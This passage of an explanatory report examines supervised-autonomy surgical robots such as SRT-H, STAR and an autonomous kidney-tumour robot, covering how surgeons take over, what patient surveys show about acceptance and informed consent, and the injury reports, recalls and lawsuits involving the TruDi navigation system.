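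A cut counted as successful if the surface was on average within 1.5 mm of the plan, so the trials measured how well the robot carried out a plan, as the early ROBODOC studies did. They used artificial bone without muscles, tendons or blood. Lu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and add that the system is sensitive to drifting sensors and to markers that briefly disappear from view. ROBODOC also cut bone accurately, but the damage that led to repeat operations was in soft tissue, which these trials left out.

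## Robots that operate while a surgeon supervises

ArthroCut computes its own movements, but a few laboratory robots also choose which step comes next. The surgeon watches and can stop or correct them, an arrangement engineers call supervised autonomy. Overriding these robots is harder because the surgeon has no finished plan to study beforehand and must judge the robot's choices as it carries them out.

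### SRT-H and its two layers

The best-known example is *SRT-H*, published in *Science Robotics* in July 2025 by Kim, Chen and colleagues, a team led from Johns Hopkins University. A research version of the da Vinci carried out one part of a gallbladder removal on ex vivo pig organs: clipping shut and cutting the cystic duct, which carries bile, and the cystic artery, which carries blood.

*ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists the 17 tasks: one grasp, six clips, two cuts and eight returns to a home position. The robot grasps the neck of the gallbladder, puts three clips on the first tube and cuts it, then does the same with the second tube. After each clip or cut, the tool returns to the home position, where a person loads a new clip or changes the instrument.

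Two learned models share the work. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains the cycle:

1. Every three seconds, the upper model processes the five latest images from the main camera. It produces the next task in words (such as "place second clip on left tube"), a possible correction in words (such as "move right arm to the right") and a yes-or-no flag for whether a correction is necessary.
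2. If the flag is yes, the lower model receives the correction. Otherwise it receives the task.
3. The lower model combines these words with images from the main camera and from small cameras on the instruments, and generates about two seconds of movement.

Because the layers communicate in words, a surgeon can command or correct the robot by speaking to it. ZME Science reports that a touchscreen also works. This is more flexible than a stop button because the surgeon can redirect one arm and leave the rest of the task to the robot. But a spoken correction takes a second or two, which is too slow to stop a cut that has already begun.

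Both models learned by imitation. Two non-clinician research assistants recorded more than 18,000 short demonstrations on 34 pig gallbladders. Some demonstrations started from a deliberate mistake, such as a missed grasp, so that the models could learn to recover.

In the test, SRT-H completed all 17 tasks on each of eight new gallbladders. Nobody intervened except to load clips and change tools. The robot made mistakes but corrected them itself. Videos on the project page for *SRT-H* (2025) show the clip applier approaching both tubes at once and overshooting its target, and the gripper missing the gallbladder. Each time, the upper model issued a correction and the robot recovered.

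The team also tested four reduced versions: one without corrective instructions, one without the instrument cameras, one without extra training on language corrections, and one with a single model in place of the two layers. They concluded that the layered design helped the robot recover from bad positions.

SRT-H was nearly 41 per cent slower than an expert surgeon, but it moved the instruments less and did so more smoothly. For this comparison, the team modified the instruments so that they only simulated clipping and cutting, which let the robot and the surgeon work on the same tissue.

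The ability to recover matters because the upper model is often wrong. It chose the right next task 97 per cent of the time, the right flag 95 per cent and the right correction 70 per cent. At one flag every three seconds, a 5 per cent error rate would mean about one wrong flag a minute. Most presumably do no harm, because the model produces a new flag three seconds later.

When a robot can correct its own mistakes, though, the supervising surgeon has a harder time knowing when to step in. A surgeon who sees the clip applier heading for both tubes can intervene or wait for the robot to correct itself. After watching it recover many times, the surgeon will reasonably wait, even when the robot is not going to recover.

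### What eight successes can establish

Eight successes out of eight do rule out a mediocre robot. If each task had only a 90 per cent chance of success, the chance of completing all 136 tasks would be less than one in a million. But the result is weak evidence about rare failures. Suppose the robot fails in a share p of operations. The chance of eight successes in a row is then (1 − p)⁸. The highest failure rate that would still produce this result at least 5 per cent of the time is:

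(1 − p)⁸ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/8) ≈ 0.31

The test therefore does not rule out a robot that fails in almost a third of operations. To bring this limit on the failure rate below 1 per cent, the team would need 299 successful operations in a row. Counting the 136 tasks separately does not help, because the limit of about 2.2 per cent per task still comes to 31 per cent per operation over 17 tasks.

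The limit also applies only to organs like the eight in the test. To collect the training data, Hansen and colleagues first dissected the tissue by hand until both tubes were clearly visible. They also excluded about 10 per cent of the organs, for instance because the artery crossed the duct or had branches. If the team chose the test organs in the same way, a robot that always failed on such anatomy could still have scored eight out of eight. Organs outside the body also do not bleed or move with breathing. The instrument cameras are currently too bulky for keyhole surgery.

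The test is even weaker evidence about human override. Nobody had to intervene, so it did not show whether a surgeon would have noticed a serious error in time.

### How STAR hands work back

An earlier machine from the same laboratory, the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR), has operated on living pigs. It stitches two ends of bowel together after a human approves its plan. It needs markers on the tissue to guide it. In Healthcare in Europe's *Robotic surgery performed on a realistic model of a gallbladder*, Axel Krieger, who leads the laboratory, likens STAR to a car driving a carefully mapped route and SRT-H to one that can navigate any road.

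STAR operated on four pigs, and researchers monitored them for a week. *Embodied Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a systematic review, reports that the joins succeeded and that wounds healed no differently. In the experiments, STAR spaced its stitches more evenly than expert surgeons and needed fewer corrections to the needle's position.

STAR still needed many adjustments. *Artificial intelligence in improving the outcome of surgical treatment in colorectal cancer* reports that STAR placed 66.28 per cent of stitches correctly at the first attempt in living animals, with an average of 0.34 hesitancies per stitch. These figures don't measure how often people intervened, but if they did so only when a first attempt failed, they adjusted at most about one stitch in three. A person who adjusts every third stitch is still taking part in the operation rather than mostly watching, as they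 would be if they adjusted one in 300.

Researchers have also used STAR to test confidence-based control, in which the robot's share of the work depends on how certain its software is. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* describes this as a blend of the surgeon's control and the robot's. In a simple version, the software calculates a confidence c between 0 and 1, and the instrument moves according to:

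movement = c × robot's command + (1 − c) × surgeon's command

The robot does most of the steering at a confidence of 0.9, and the surgeon does most of it at 0.2. A system can also stop when confidence falls below a set threshold and hand the task over entirely. Cho and colleagues report in their mini-review that STAR's version of this approach reduced the operator's working time compared with manual control.

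A warning from the robot that something may be wrong helps with the hardest part of supervision, which is noticing problems unaided. But it works only for errors that lower the software's confidence. Suppose 10 stitches in 100 are about to go wrong, and the software flags eight of them along with 20 good ones. The surgeon handles those 28 stitches and the robot places the other 72, two of them badly. Those two are especially dangerous because the surgeon has learned to expect a warning. A stricter threshold would catch more errors but leave the surgeon with more stitches to place. SRT-H's developers are also considering uncertainty warnings.

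### Approval before every cut

A robot that removes kidney tumours keeps its supervisor much busier. In *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy*, Kilmer, Henrich and colleagues (2026) had it remove tumours from gel models of four patients' kidneys. In this operation, the surgeon aims to remove the tumour with a thin layer of healthy tissue around it, called the margin, and keep the rest of the kidney.

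Kilmer and colleagues chose not to use SRT-H's approach of making small errors and recovering from them. A badly placed clip is visible, but a cut into a tumour may go unnoticed until a pathologist examines the tissue hours or days later. By then the cut may have spread cancer cells, which cannot be undone.

Before the operation, the team trains a model on simulated cuts through a 3D copy of the patient's kidney. During the operation, a depth camera records the visible surface, and the model infers where the tumour lies underneath. The software then displays its planned next cut. If the supervisor approves, one arm cuts with an electrically heated needle. For deeper cuts, the other arm also lifts the tumour by suction. If the supervisor rejects the plan, the robot takes a new image and plans again. The cycle repeats for each slice of about 3 mm.

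The researchers compared this method with a version that used only one image, taken at the start, and with a surgeon operating by hand.

| | Robot with a new image for each cut | Robot with one image | Surgeon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours removed with a clear margin | 8 of 8 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Closest cut to the tumour, on average | 2.2 mm | Not measurable | 0.6 mm |
| Kidney tissue removed, on average | 11.6 cm³ | 7.4 cm³ | 5.2 cm³ |
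| Average time | 12 min 2 s | 6 min 31 s | 3 min 46 s |

When the robot had only one image to work from, it punctured three tumours, and the supervisor stopped the fourth operation when two tools came too close together. New images during the operation matter because the kidney stretches as the robot lifts the tumour.

The robot and its supervisor achieved the eight successes together. The robot made 77 cuts, and the supervisor had it plan again 20 times. If each new plan replaced a rejected one, the supervisor rejected about one plan in five. Two operations needed no new plans, while one needed eight. Without the supervisor, some of the rejected plans might have led to a punctured tumour, or all of them might have been harmless.

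The supervisor asked for a new plan when the model's picture of the kidney differed substantially from what was visible. Stray background points in the depth image caused these errors. When the researchers left out a step that removes such points, the average error in the tumour's position rose from 2.1 to 13.2 mm. An error that large is fairly easy to see on a screen, but a plan that runs 3 mm too close to the tumour would be much harder to reject, because in the later cuts the surrounding tissue hides the tumour from the supervisor as well. The surgeon's own cuts came within a millimetre of the tumour in every operation, possibly for the same reason.

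The results do not show that the robot is safer than a surgeon, and Kilmer and colleagues do not claim this. They cite a figure that 5.5 per cent of operations on patients leave cancer at the edge of the removed tissue. At that rate, a surgeon would get eight clear margins in a row 64 per cent of the time. The gel kidneys also did not bleed, unlike real ones.

### Living animals and patients

In September 2026, a South Korean team reported that a robot trained on a surgeon's demonstrations had removed the appendix from living rabbits (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026, *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*). The team attached sensors to the surgeon's ordinary keyhole instruments, recorded 849 demonstrations on four rabbits, and then had a two-armed robot operate on four others. The robot completed three of the operations, including the final cut with electric current, in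 15 to 34 seconds each. In the fourth, the surgeon handed control to the robot while one of its arms was in an awkward position. A safety program stopped the robot before it touched any tissue, and the surgeon finished by hand. All four rabbits survived the week of observation.

The surgeon could take back control at any moment, and also pressed a key to tell the robot whether to approach, lift or cut, which it could not decide itself. In SRT-H, the upper model selects the next step. Software designed to recognise the stage from video matched the surgeon's choice only 24.6 per cent of the time. In a simulator, when the robot was given the stage predicted by such software instead of the correct one, its success rate fell from 81 to 25 per cent.

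Other teams have tested their systems on living animals. The Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK) announced in 2025 that its AI held back tissue, picked up gauze and clipped blood vessels in a live animal. In December 2025 the Chinese company MicroPort MedBot had its Toumai robot operate on the bile duct of a 30 kg pig. According to Firstpost, the robot completed 88 per cent of the steps at the first attempt and the rest after corrections. This result comes from a company statement about one pig, so it is weaker evidence than the rabbit study.

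Moving the camera is an easier task to delegate. *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance*, from September 2026, describes a robot that controlled the camera throughout complete operations in vivo. The view was consistently better than with a human assistant, and the reported workload was lower. The surgeon also has time to respond to a poor camera movement, because it spoils the view without cutting anything.

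In late 2026, surgeons still controlled the robots used on patients, except for machines that cut bone or prostate tissue according to an approved plan. *Augmenting colonoscopy with artificial intelligence and robotic assistance*, an October review, places robots in clinical use mostly at the lower levels of autonomy. Even the humanoid robots that operated in San Diego in July 2026 followed a surgeon's movements, according to UC San Diego. This evidence doesn't rule out an early patient trial of a soft-tissue robot with learned control, but the tests described here went no further than animals.

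### The takeover problem

Before such robots can treat patients, their makers need to show that a surgeon can rescue an operation that goes wrong. For example, a surgeon would need to take over if a robot like SRT-H were about to clip the bile duct together with the artery. Taking over requires five successive steps.

1. **Notice.** The surgeon sees that the clip applier has reached too far.
2. **Understand.** The surgeon works out whether it is aiming at both tubes or only passing behind one of them.
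3. **Decide.** The surgeon chooses between waiting, speaking a correction, stopping the robot and taking the controls.
4. **Regain control.** The surgeon gets both hands on the controls and adjusts to the position in which the robot left the instruments.
5. **Repair.** The surgeon removes the clip, checks the duct for damage and finishes the task.

Nobody appears to have published measured times for this whole chain in surgery. The closest figure is a calculation based on the speed limit Kilmer and colleagues set for their robot. At 2 mm a second while cutting, the needle would take three seconds to cross a 6 mm margin. The arms stop within 0.008 seconds of a halt command, so the supervisor would have nearly all of that time to respond. The window is often shorter, though, because the needle came within 2.2 mm of the tumour on average at its closest. If it had turned towards the tumour at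 that point, the supervisor would have had about 1.1 seconds.

A slower robot gives the surgeon more time to notice an error and stop it, but no more time to repair the damage. If the robot has cut an artery, the time available for repair depends on how fast the patient is bleeding.

The supervisor's task in these experiments was also easier than it would be in routine use. In the kidney operations, the supervisor had to judge a plan about once a minute. In the rabbits, the robot operated for at most 34 seconds at a time. Neither experiment required the supervisor to react to a sudden failure after a long, uneventful stretch, when attention is most likely to drift.

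A simulator study could fill this gap. Surgeons would watch a robot work for half an hour or more before it made an error without warning. An eye tracker could record when they first looked at the problem, and the simulator could record when they stopped the robot and when they controlled any bleeding. Varying the number of earlier errors would show whether a more reliable robot makes its supervisors slower to react.

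### Why a stop button is not always safe

Stopping the robot before understanding the problem works well when the robot is holding nothing and has left nothing unfinished. SRT-H is often in this state because it returns the clipping and cutting tool to its home position eight times in each operation.

Stopping a robot mid-task can create a new problem. If a clip applier freezes half-closed on an artery, it may squeeze the artery without sealing it. Pulling the tool away could tear the vessel, while leaving it in place blocks the surgeon's access. If scissors stop partway through an artery whose clips have slipped, the artery bleeds until someone closes it. In both cases, the safest response may be to finish the clip or keep hold of the vessel while the surgeon takes over. This danger could not have shown up in SRT-H's test, because a pig organ on a bench has no blood pressure.

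Electric cutting tools add another complication because movement and current have separate controls. On the kidney robot, a software command halts the arms, but an assistant has to unplug a cable to cut power to the needle. If the arms stop first, the needle may keep burning the tissue around it. The rabbit robot partly addresses this by switching on the current only when its software has requested it twice in a row, the jaws of the cutting instrument are closed, and an operator has released a safety lock.

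A useful stop function therefore has to depend on what the robot is doing, so the software must recognise the current step correctly. The rabbit robot's software failed to do this about three times out of four. If the software misidentified the step, the robot might finish placing a clip on the wrong tube when the surgeon wanted it to freeze. Surgeons probably need both a command that makes the robot safe and a separate one that simply stops all movement.

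### Is supervision enough?

On the project page, SRT-H's developers argue that a robot doesn't have to be perfect, but should recover from small mistakes itself and remain easy for people to guide when something unexpected happens. In The Robot Report, Ji Woong Kim says that "AI models can be made reliable enough for surgical autonomy". The robot's instructions are in words, which could also help a supervising surgeon. If the robot displayed each instruction before acting on it, the surgeon could catch "cut the left tube" while a clip was still missing, instead of having to infer the mistake from the movement of the scissors.

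The main objection is that supervision gets harder as the robot improves. Suppose a surgeon has to take over from the robot once in 300 operations and supervises 150 a year. That surgeon would take over about once every two years, probably in an unusual case, because the robot already handles the ordinary problems. Even if the surgeon's skills have not declined, they may not have been following the operation closely enough to know what the robot has just done. *Human-centric digital twins in industry 5.0* similarly warns that factory workers can lose awareness of the situation when automation does too much without communicating clearly, and recommends that workers always know what the robot controls and how to regain authority.

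Both sides could be right, depending on how long the robot can safely wait. If it can pause before an irreversible step, as the kidney robot does, the surgeon has time to think and can often reject the plan instead of having to take over. Surgeons may still approve bad plans, as they did with most of the wrong cutting lines they saw in the gallbladder experiment, but at least they don't have to react before the robot acts. When an artery is already bleeding, the robot cannot safely wait, and a supervisor who has been idle for an hour is poorly prepared to help.

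Another option is for the surgeon and robot to share control. Cho and colleagues describe a system for drilling screw holes in the spine that combines the surgeon's movements with the robot's, provides touch feedback and accounts for where the surgeon is looking. It performed better than either full human or full robot control.

Hansen and colleagues justify their work on autonomy partly by a predicted shortage of about 20,000 general surgeons in the United States by 2030. Under shared control, however, a robot needs a surgeon's full attention, so it does little to relieve that shortage unless it also makes operations faster. So far, SRT-H and the kidney robot have been slower than surgeons. Having one surgeon watch several robots would save more of surgeons' time, but that surgeon would be even less prepared to take over any one of them.

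## What patients will let a robot decide

Patients would probably object to one surgeon watching several robots. Wu, Varnado and colleagues (2026), in *Patients’ perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery*, interviewed 50 people who had had surgery in the past few years. All of them expected the surgeon to be physically present, even if a robot did the operating. But 56 per cent said they were highly willing to have an operation in which the robot performed some actions by itself.

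The team interviewed patients of Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville by video between April and July 2025, and made a point of including women and members of minorities. They contacted 572 of about 25,000 eligible patients. The 50 who took part each received a $50 gift card for an interview that usually lasted 45 to 60 minutes. People who agree to talk about robots for that long may have stronger views than those who decline. But the participants were not especially well informed, as eight of them did not know whether their own surgery had involved a robot.

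Each interview began with a short introduction to today's surgeon-controlled robots and the partly autonomous ones in development. The interviewers mentioned several benefits of the new robots, which may have made some patients keener on them. They also avoided the term "AI". An older Pew survey of 11,004 American adults did use it, and Becker's ASC reported the main result under the title *59% of Americans don't want AI robots used during surgery*. The two studies differ in too many ways to show how much the term itself affects people's answers.

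### Moving the instruments and making the decisions

Wu and colleagues asked patients how willing they were to have surgery with such a robot in general, and then to let it control six things: planning, decisions during surgery, the instruments, taking account of the patient's preferences, changes of plan such as halting the operation, and decisions that could cause a disability. Patients answered on a five-point scale from "not at all" to "extremely", and the researchers counted only the top two answers as high willingness.

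Among the patients interviewed, 43 per cent were highly willing when the robot controlled the instruments, but only 14 per cent were when it controlled decisions that could cause a disability. The paper's abstract gives the first figure as 46 per cent, but in such a small group the difference is only one or two people. The margin of error is much larger, running from about 42 to 69 per cent for the overall figure of 56 per cent, so the interviews cannot establish that most patients would be willing.

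More patients were highly willing to let a robot perform part of an operation in general than to let it control the instruments. This is odd, because a robot has to control instruments to perform part of an operation. Some patients may have agreed to the general idea without picturing the robot making a cut.

Patients also rated separately how much control the surgeon and the robot should have over each of the six. Nearly all wanted the surgeon to have a high level of control over everything, yet 38 per cent also wanted the robot to have a high level of control over the instruments. "High" meant more than equal control, so some patients must have wanted both the surgeon and the robot to have more than half. Those ratings make sense if the robot moves the instruments and the surgeon can overrule it, but not if the two are dividing up a fixed amount of control.

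Controlling the instruments will be hard to separate in practice from making decisions that could disable a patient. A cutter that moves 2 mm too far next to a nerve can disable a patient, even if no one calls the movement a decision. The experimental kidney robot comes close to what these patients seem to want, because a supervisor approves every cut. SRT-H chooses its next step and carries it out, so a patient who lets it control the instruments is also letting it make decisions that could cause lasting harm.

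### A surgeon who can step in

The patients wanted a surgeon present mainly for the surgeon's medical knowledge and experience, and for human qualities such as empathy, which they did not trust a robot to reproduce. Many also worried that the robot would malfunction, as everyday technology does, and mentioned glitches, power cuts and hacking. One woman feared a fault that would leave it "too late for the surgeon to correct". Patients expected the surgeon to adapt when something changed during the operation, and they valued the trust they had built with their surgeon before it. A woman who was happy to ride in a driverless car still wanted a human to make the final decision in surgery.

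The patients were less sure that the surgeon would be able to step in. One woman imagined a robot failing after doing the whole operation up to that point, and asked, "does the surgeon actually know how to finish the surgery?" Wu and colleagues consider this worry justified, citing evidence of skill loss among doctors who use AI in colonoscopy. If the patients are right, the surgeon's presence is only partly reassuring, because a surgeon who is out of practice can stop the robot but may struggle to complete the operation.

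Insisting on the surgeon's presence also limits one benefit patients hoped for. Some, including a woman who had travelled four hours to hospital, thought robots could bring surgery to places with few surgeons. A robot that needs a surgeon beside it cannot operate where there is none, although it might help a local surgeon do harder operations. Reduced fatigue is more compatible with having a surgeon present. One man, whose own operation had been fifth or sixth on the day's list, liked the idea of a robot that does not get tired.

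### Which robot did people have in mind?

Larger surveys also suggest that people prefer a surgeon to stay in charge, but they describe the robots differently. Shen, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Factors Shaping Public Perceptions of a Range of Robotic Technologies in Surgery*, surveyed 1,221 American adults online in October 2020. They described three kinds of robot:

- A surgical extender moves only when the surgeon moves it.
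- A semiautonomous robot gives the surgeon guidance but does not act without the surgeon's input.
- An autonomous robot performs tasks without direct human interaction.

Respondents viewed the first two more favourably than the third. But in this survey "semiautonomous" meant something like an overlay that suggests where to cut, whereas in the Vanderbilt interviews it meant a robot that might do the cutting. A robot that operates while a surgeon watches fits none of the three descriptions well, so the survey is a poor guide to opinion on supervised autonomy.

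Shen and colleagues also modelled what drives these attitudes. People were more favourable if they expected little lost time or inconvenience (β = 0.71), or thought the technology was physically safe (0.61) or reliable (0.53). Perceived usefulness and the opinions of friends and family had no clear effect. In the abstract, Shen and colleagues play down the risk of lost time, even though it was the strongest predictor in their model.

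The results for safety and reliability are also doubtful. Cronbach's alpha measures how consistently people answer questions meant to measure the same thing, and the researchers treat values below 0.5 as low. It was 0.75 for time, but 0.22 for safety and 0.26 for reliability. The model is therefore weak evidence that patients care most about safety, though surgeons may be right to think so.

How researchers count answers can affect reported acceptance as much as the robot they describe. *Surveying public attitudes towards the use of surgery robots in Europe* (Jain and Fosch-Villaronga, 2022) reports that 63 per cent of 750 Europeans, about half of them aged 25 or under, were comfortable with fully autonomous surgery. With medical supervision, the figure rose to 88 per cent. The 63 per cent includes 196 people who were only "slightly comfortable", and without them it falls to 37 per cent.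 The Vanderbilt study would probably have excluded them, since it did not count "somewhat willing" as high willingness.

Average ratings can also obscure divided opinions. In a Dutch master's thesis, *Exploring Factors Influencing Patients Willingness to Consent to (Robotic-Assisted) Total Hip Arthroplasty*, Lemmens (2025) asked 305 people about five ways of performing a hip replacement. Trust and willingness to consent were highest for a surgeon using a robot. Both were higher for manual surgery than for a closely supervised autonomous robot, but when participants had to pick one method, they preferred the autonomous robot to manual surgery. Perhaps the autonomous robot had both keen supporters and firm opponents, while few people felt strongly about manual surgery.

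A more basic problem is that many people do not know who controls a surgical robot. In *Public Perceptions and Determinants of Preference for Robotic-Assisted Surgery*, Elhadi, Abdullahi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 508 people in the United Arab Emirates, most of them with university degrees. Although 85 per cent had heard of robotic surgery, only 38 per cent knew that a surgeon operates the robot's arms from a console. A third preferred robotic surgery and half preferred a traditional surgeon. Sixty-one per cent thought robots more precise than human surgeons, but 31 per cent would refuse robotic surgery even if it were the only treatment available.

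Some of these people may have been refusing a robot that operates alone, which nobody was offering them. Their answers are therefore weak evidence of how they would feel about a da Vinci. The answers also don't show what people think of autonomous robots, because the researchers did not establish what each respondent imagined or whether they thought a surgeon could stop it. *Patient Perceptions of Minimally Invasive Robotic Surgery*, a review of 12 studies with 35,769 participants, found that many people mistakenly believed the robot operated autonomously.

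Correcting the misunderstanding about the surgeon's role might not make robots much more popular. In the Emirates, 35 per cent of those who understood the role preferred robotic surgery, compared with 32 per cent of the rest. The groups differed more in their preference for a traditional surgeon, at 42 per cent of those who understood and 55 per cent of the others. After adjustment for other factors, only the belief that robotic surgery is safe predicted a preference for it.

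Even patients who have had robotic surgery may not understand the robot's role. Watkins, Skaggs and Mikhail (2026), in *Patient perception of robotic-assisted spine surgery*, surveyed 116 spine patients in Los Angeles, including 15 whose surgeons had used a robot. Three of those 15 were unsure whether their surgeon had used one. Of all 116, 69 per cent thought a robot could perform most or all of the operation, though "perform" might mean guiding a drill or deciding where to drill. Researchers would get more useful answers if they described one operation, explained what the robot does and who can stop it, and checked that patients understood before asking whether they would agree to it.

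### What informed consent would have to say

Surgeons usually deal with this confusion by telling patients that the robot does nothing by itself. *Humanization of Surgical Care in the Robotic Age* recommends explaining that robots are surgeon-controlled instruments, not autonomous agents. This is good advice for the da Vinci, but the explanation would be false for a robot that clips an artery by itself.

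In *How Should Surgeons Consider Emerging Innovations in Artificial Intelligence and Robotics?*, Chappell and Teven (2023) argue that the surgeon must explain when the automated parts of an operation occur and what the surgeon does during them. The surgeon should also admit what remains unknown, including how the software reaches its decisions. If the patient prefers the standard operation, the surgeon should perform it or refer the patient to someone who can.

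For a robot that works under supervision, a patient would need to know at least four things:

- **Which steps the robot performs.** Of the Vanderbilt patients, 98 per cent wanted to know how the surgeon would use the robot. "It clips and cuts two small tubes, and I do the rest" is more informative than a level of autonomy, which even experts assign differently. If the robot chooses its own next step, the surgeon cannot list every action in advance but can state its limits, such as no cutting without approval.
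- **Who can stop it.** The patient should know whether this person will be in the room, whether they will be watching anyone else's operation, and whether they approve each step or intervene only when something looks wrong. If a technician helps to run the robot, the surgeon should explain that too. Some people in the Dutch survey found a technician reassuring, while others took one as a sign that the system might fail.
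- **How often surgeons have had to intervene.** This was not among the 18 items that Wu and colleagues asked patients to choose from, but in open questions patients wanted to know about failures and malfunctions. The surgeon should give the number of operations as well, because a short run without interventions, like SRT-H's, is weak evidence about rare failures.
- **What happens then.** The patient should know who would finish the operation, whether it would require a larger incision, and how often that surgeon still does the operation without the robot. Chappell and Teven recommend having a second surgeon available if the first is not comfortable with open surgery.

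The rate at which surgeons take over from the robot can mislead patients who are not also told how the operations turned out. Suppose surgeons took over in 12 of 400 operations, and five patients were seriously injured, three of them in operations where nobody took over. The takeover rate of 3 per cent does not show that five patients were injured despite supervision. Patients also need to know how often the same injuries happen when surgeons operate by hand.

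### Where patients and surgeons disagree

Surgeons may not consider all of this essential. Char, Hills and colleagues (2013), in *Informed consent for innovative surgery*, asked 383 patients and 85 surgeons in San Francisco about a new robotic operation to remove part of the liver. The table gives the share who thought a patient needed each piece of information to decide.

| Information | Patients | Surgeons |
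|---|---|---|
| Technical details of the procedure | 57% | 20% |
| How many times the surgeon has done it | 68% | 41% |
| Other surgeons' results | 54% | 28% |
| Whether the procedure is new or standard | 63% | 65% |
| Known risks | 77% | 75% |
| Possible unknown risks | 75% | 78% |

The two groups agreed about risks and novelty but not about technique and track record. With an autonomous robot, technique includes which steps it performs, and track record includes how often surgeons have had to take over. A surgeon could therefore tell a patient everything that most surgeons consider essential without saying whether the surgeon or the robot will do the cutting. The survey dates from 2009 and 2010 and included no questions about autonomy, so surgeons might answer differently today.

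The law does not always require what patients want. Char and colleagues describe an American case in which a surgeon had practised keyhole gallbladder removal only on three pigs and did not tell his patient, who suffered a bile duct injury. The court held that he had no duty to disclose his inexperience. According to *Discussing surgical innovation with patients*, British law has moved towards the patient's view since the 2015 Montgomery ruling. In Germany, the ROBODOC judgment requires a warning that a new method may carry unknown risks.

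Surgeons also don't always tell patients what they say patients should know. Elliott, Ochieng and colleagues (2022), in *What Are Patients Told About Innovative Surgical Procedures?*, analysed recordings of 37 consultations in British hospitals about new procedures, several of them robotic. The clinicians had said in interviews that patients should know a procedure was new. They described possible benefits in all 37 consultations, but told patients explicitly in only 10 that the procedure was new. They described risks specific to it in 12 and admitted limited experience in six. In some consultations they called the operation "exactly the same" as the established one.

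None of the 37 patients declined the new procedure. Those who heard about the surgeon's limited experience understood that the procedure was new. Those who heard that the evidence was limited seemed comfortable with the uncertainty because they trusted their surgeon. Surgeons who are candid may therefore lose fewer patients than they fear. But patients who trust their surgeon may agree without understanding what the robot will do. Watkins and colleagues suggest asking patients to explain in their own words what the surgeon and the robot each do. With an autonomous robot, the surgeon could also ask them who can stop it and who would finish the operation.

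## The TruDi injury claims and what the law asks of surgeons and makers

The TruDi Navigation System shows an ear, nose and throat surgeon where a hand-held instrument is inside the patient's head. It is not a robot and never moves an instrument, but its history is relevant to surgical robots because surgeons acted on a position that software displayed, and two injured patients say the software misled their surgeons.

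The Hearing Review's *Acclarent Launches TruDi 3D Navigation System ENT Procedures* describes the original TruDi as an electromagnetic system that follows the instrument and displays its position on images of the patient. The seller, Acclarent, then belonged to Johnson & Johnson. In 2021 Acclarent added two machine-learning features, which Surgical Robotics Technology's *Acclarent Launches First AI-Powered ENT Navigation Technology* calls TruSeg and TruPath. The software labels parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon picks.

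### What the injury reports can show

Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) compared the reports the FDA received before and after this change.

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Period | About three years | About four years, to November 2025 |
| Reports of malfunctions or injuries | 8 | At least 100 |
| Reports per year | About 3 | About 25 |
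| Injuries | 1 report | At least 10 people |
| Number of operations | Not given | Not given |

Most of the injuries allegedly happened when the system gave surgeons the wrong location for their instruments. Fluid from around the brain reportedly leaked from one patient's nose, and a surgeon reportedly punctured the base of another patient's skull. Two patients had strokes after damage to a carotid artery, which carries blood to the brain.

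Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong. It said there is "no credible evidence" of a causal link between the system or its AI and any injury.

The company is right about the limits of the reports. Anyone can file one without establishing a cause, several can describe the same incident, and many incidents are never reported. The biggest gap is in the last row of the table. To use invented figures, if surgeons had used TruDi in 2,000 operations before the change and 25,000 afterwards, both periods would have the same rate of four reports per 1,000 operations. A new product's sales usually grow, and publicity about a fault encourages people to report it. The increase in reports is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't reliably show how much more dangerous the device became.

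A device's inclusion on the FDA's list of AI devices is also little evidence of what caused a fault. Reuters found at least 1,401 reports about listed devices between 2021 and October 2025, and only 115 of them, about 8 per cent, mentioned software, algorithms or programming. That could be an undercount, because a surgeon who sees an instrument in the wrong place on a screen may not know why.

### Three recalls with different causes

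TruDi had problems displaying positions correctly before it had AI. In March 2019, Acclarent recalled three lots of suction instruments because faulty calibration made the system show the tip's orientation incorrectly, according to RecallCheck's *TruDi NAV Suction, TDNS090Z, 90 Degree Tip Angle*. RecallCheck's *TruDi NAV Suction Instruments* lists a recall of another 1,543 suction instruments for incorrect calibration in November 2021, within weeks of the AI launch. Faulty calibration could therefore explain some of the later reports without AI having contributed.

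The third recall did involve software. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) concerns a curette, a scraping instrument, used with version 2.3.1 of the TruDi software. The screen showed the curette's tip in the wrong place. The notice covers 141 systems and lists possible consequences including a leak of brain fluid, damage to vision and damage to the base of the skull. Acclarent told customers to stop using the curette with the system until they had installed version 2.3.2.

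The FDA gives the cause as "Software Design Change", so the notice is better evidence of a software fault than the injury reports are. But it does not mention AI, and an ordinary programming error could have the same effect. The notice also doesn't match either lawsuit well, because it covers only the curette, and both patients had a procedure that uses a balloon.

### What the surgeon could have checked

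A surgeon can test a navigation display by touching a landmark easily recognised through the endoscope (the camera in the nose) and checking whether the screen shows the instrument there. This catches a large registration error but can miss a small rotation, which matters more at greater depth in the head.

The surgeon also has to do the check with the instrument they are about to use. In the 2023 recall, a surgeon could have confirmed the display with a pointer and then picked up a curette that the same system showed in the wrong place. Touching a landmark also does not test the AI's labels. If the software tracks the instrument accurately but outlines an artery in the wrong place, the instrument will still appear in the correct position, and the surgeon would have to compare the outline with the original scan to catch the error.

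Looking at the tissue may not help either. The carotid arteries run beside the sphenoid sinus, the deepest of the sinuses, behind a wall of bone that is often thin. A surgeon who sees nothing alarming through the endoscope may still be a few millimetres from a carotid artery.

So a careful surgeon could have caught some of the possible faults but would probably have missed others. The courts would need to find out which faults, if any, occurred in these operations.

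### The two lawsuits

Erin Ralph had her operation in Fort Worth in June 2022. She alleges in her lawsuit that TruDi "misled and misdirected" her surgeon, that a carotid artery was injured, and that a clot formed. She had a stroke, and surgeons later removed part of her skull to give her brain room to swell. Donna Fernihough had the same kind of operation in May 2023, and she alleges in her suit that a carotid artery "blew". She had a stroke the same day.

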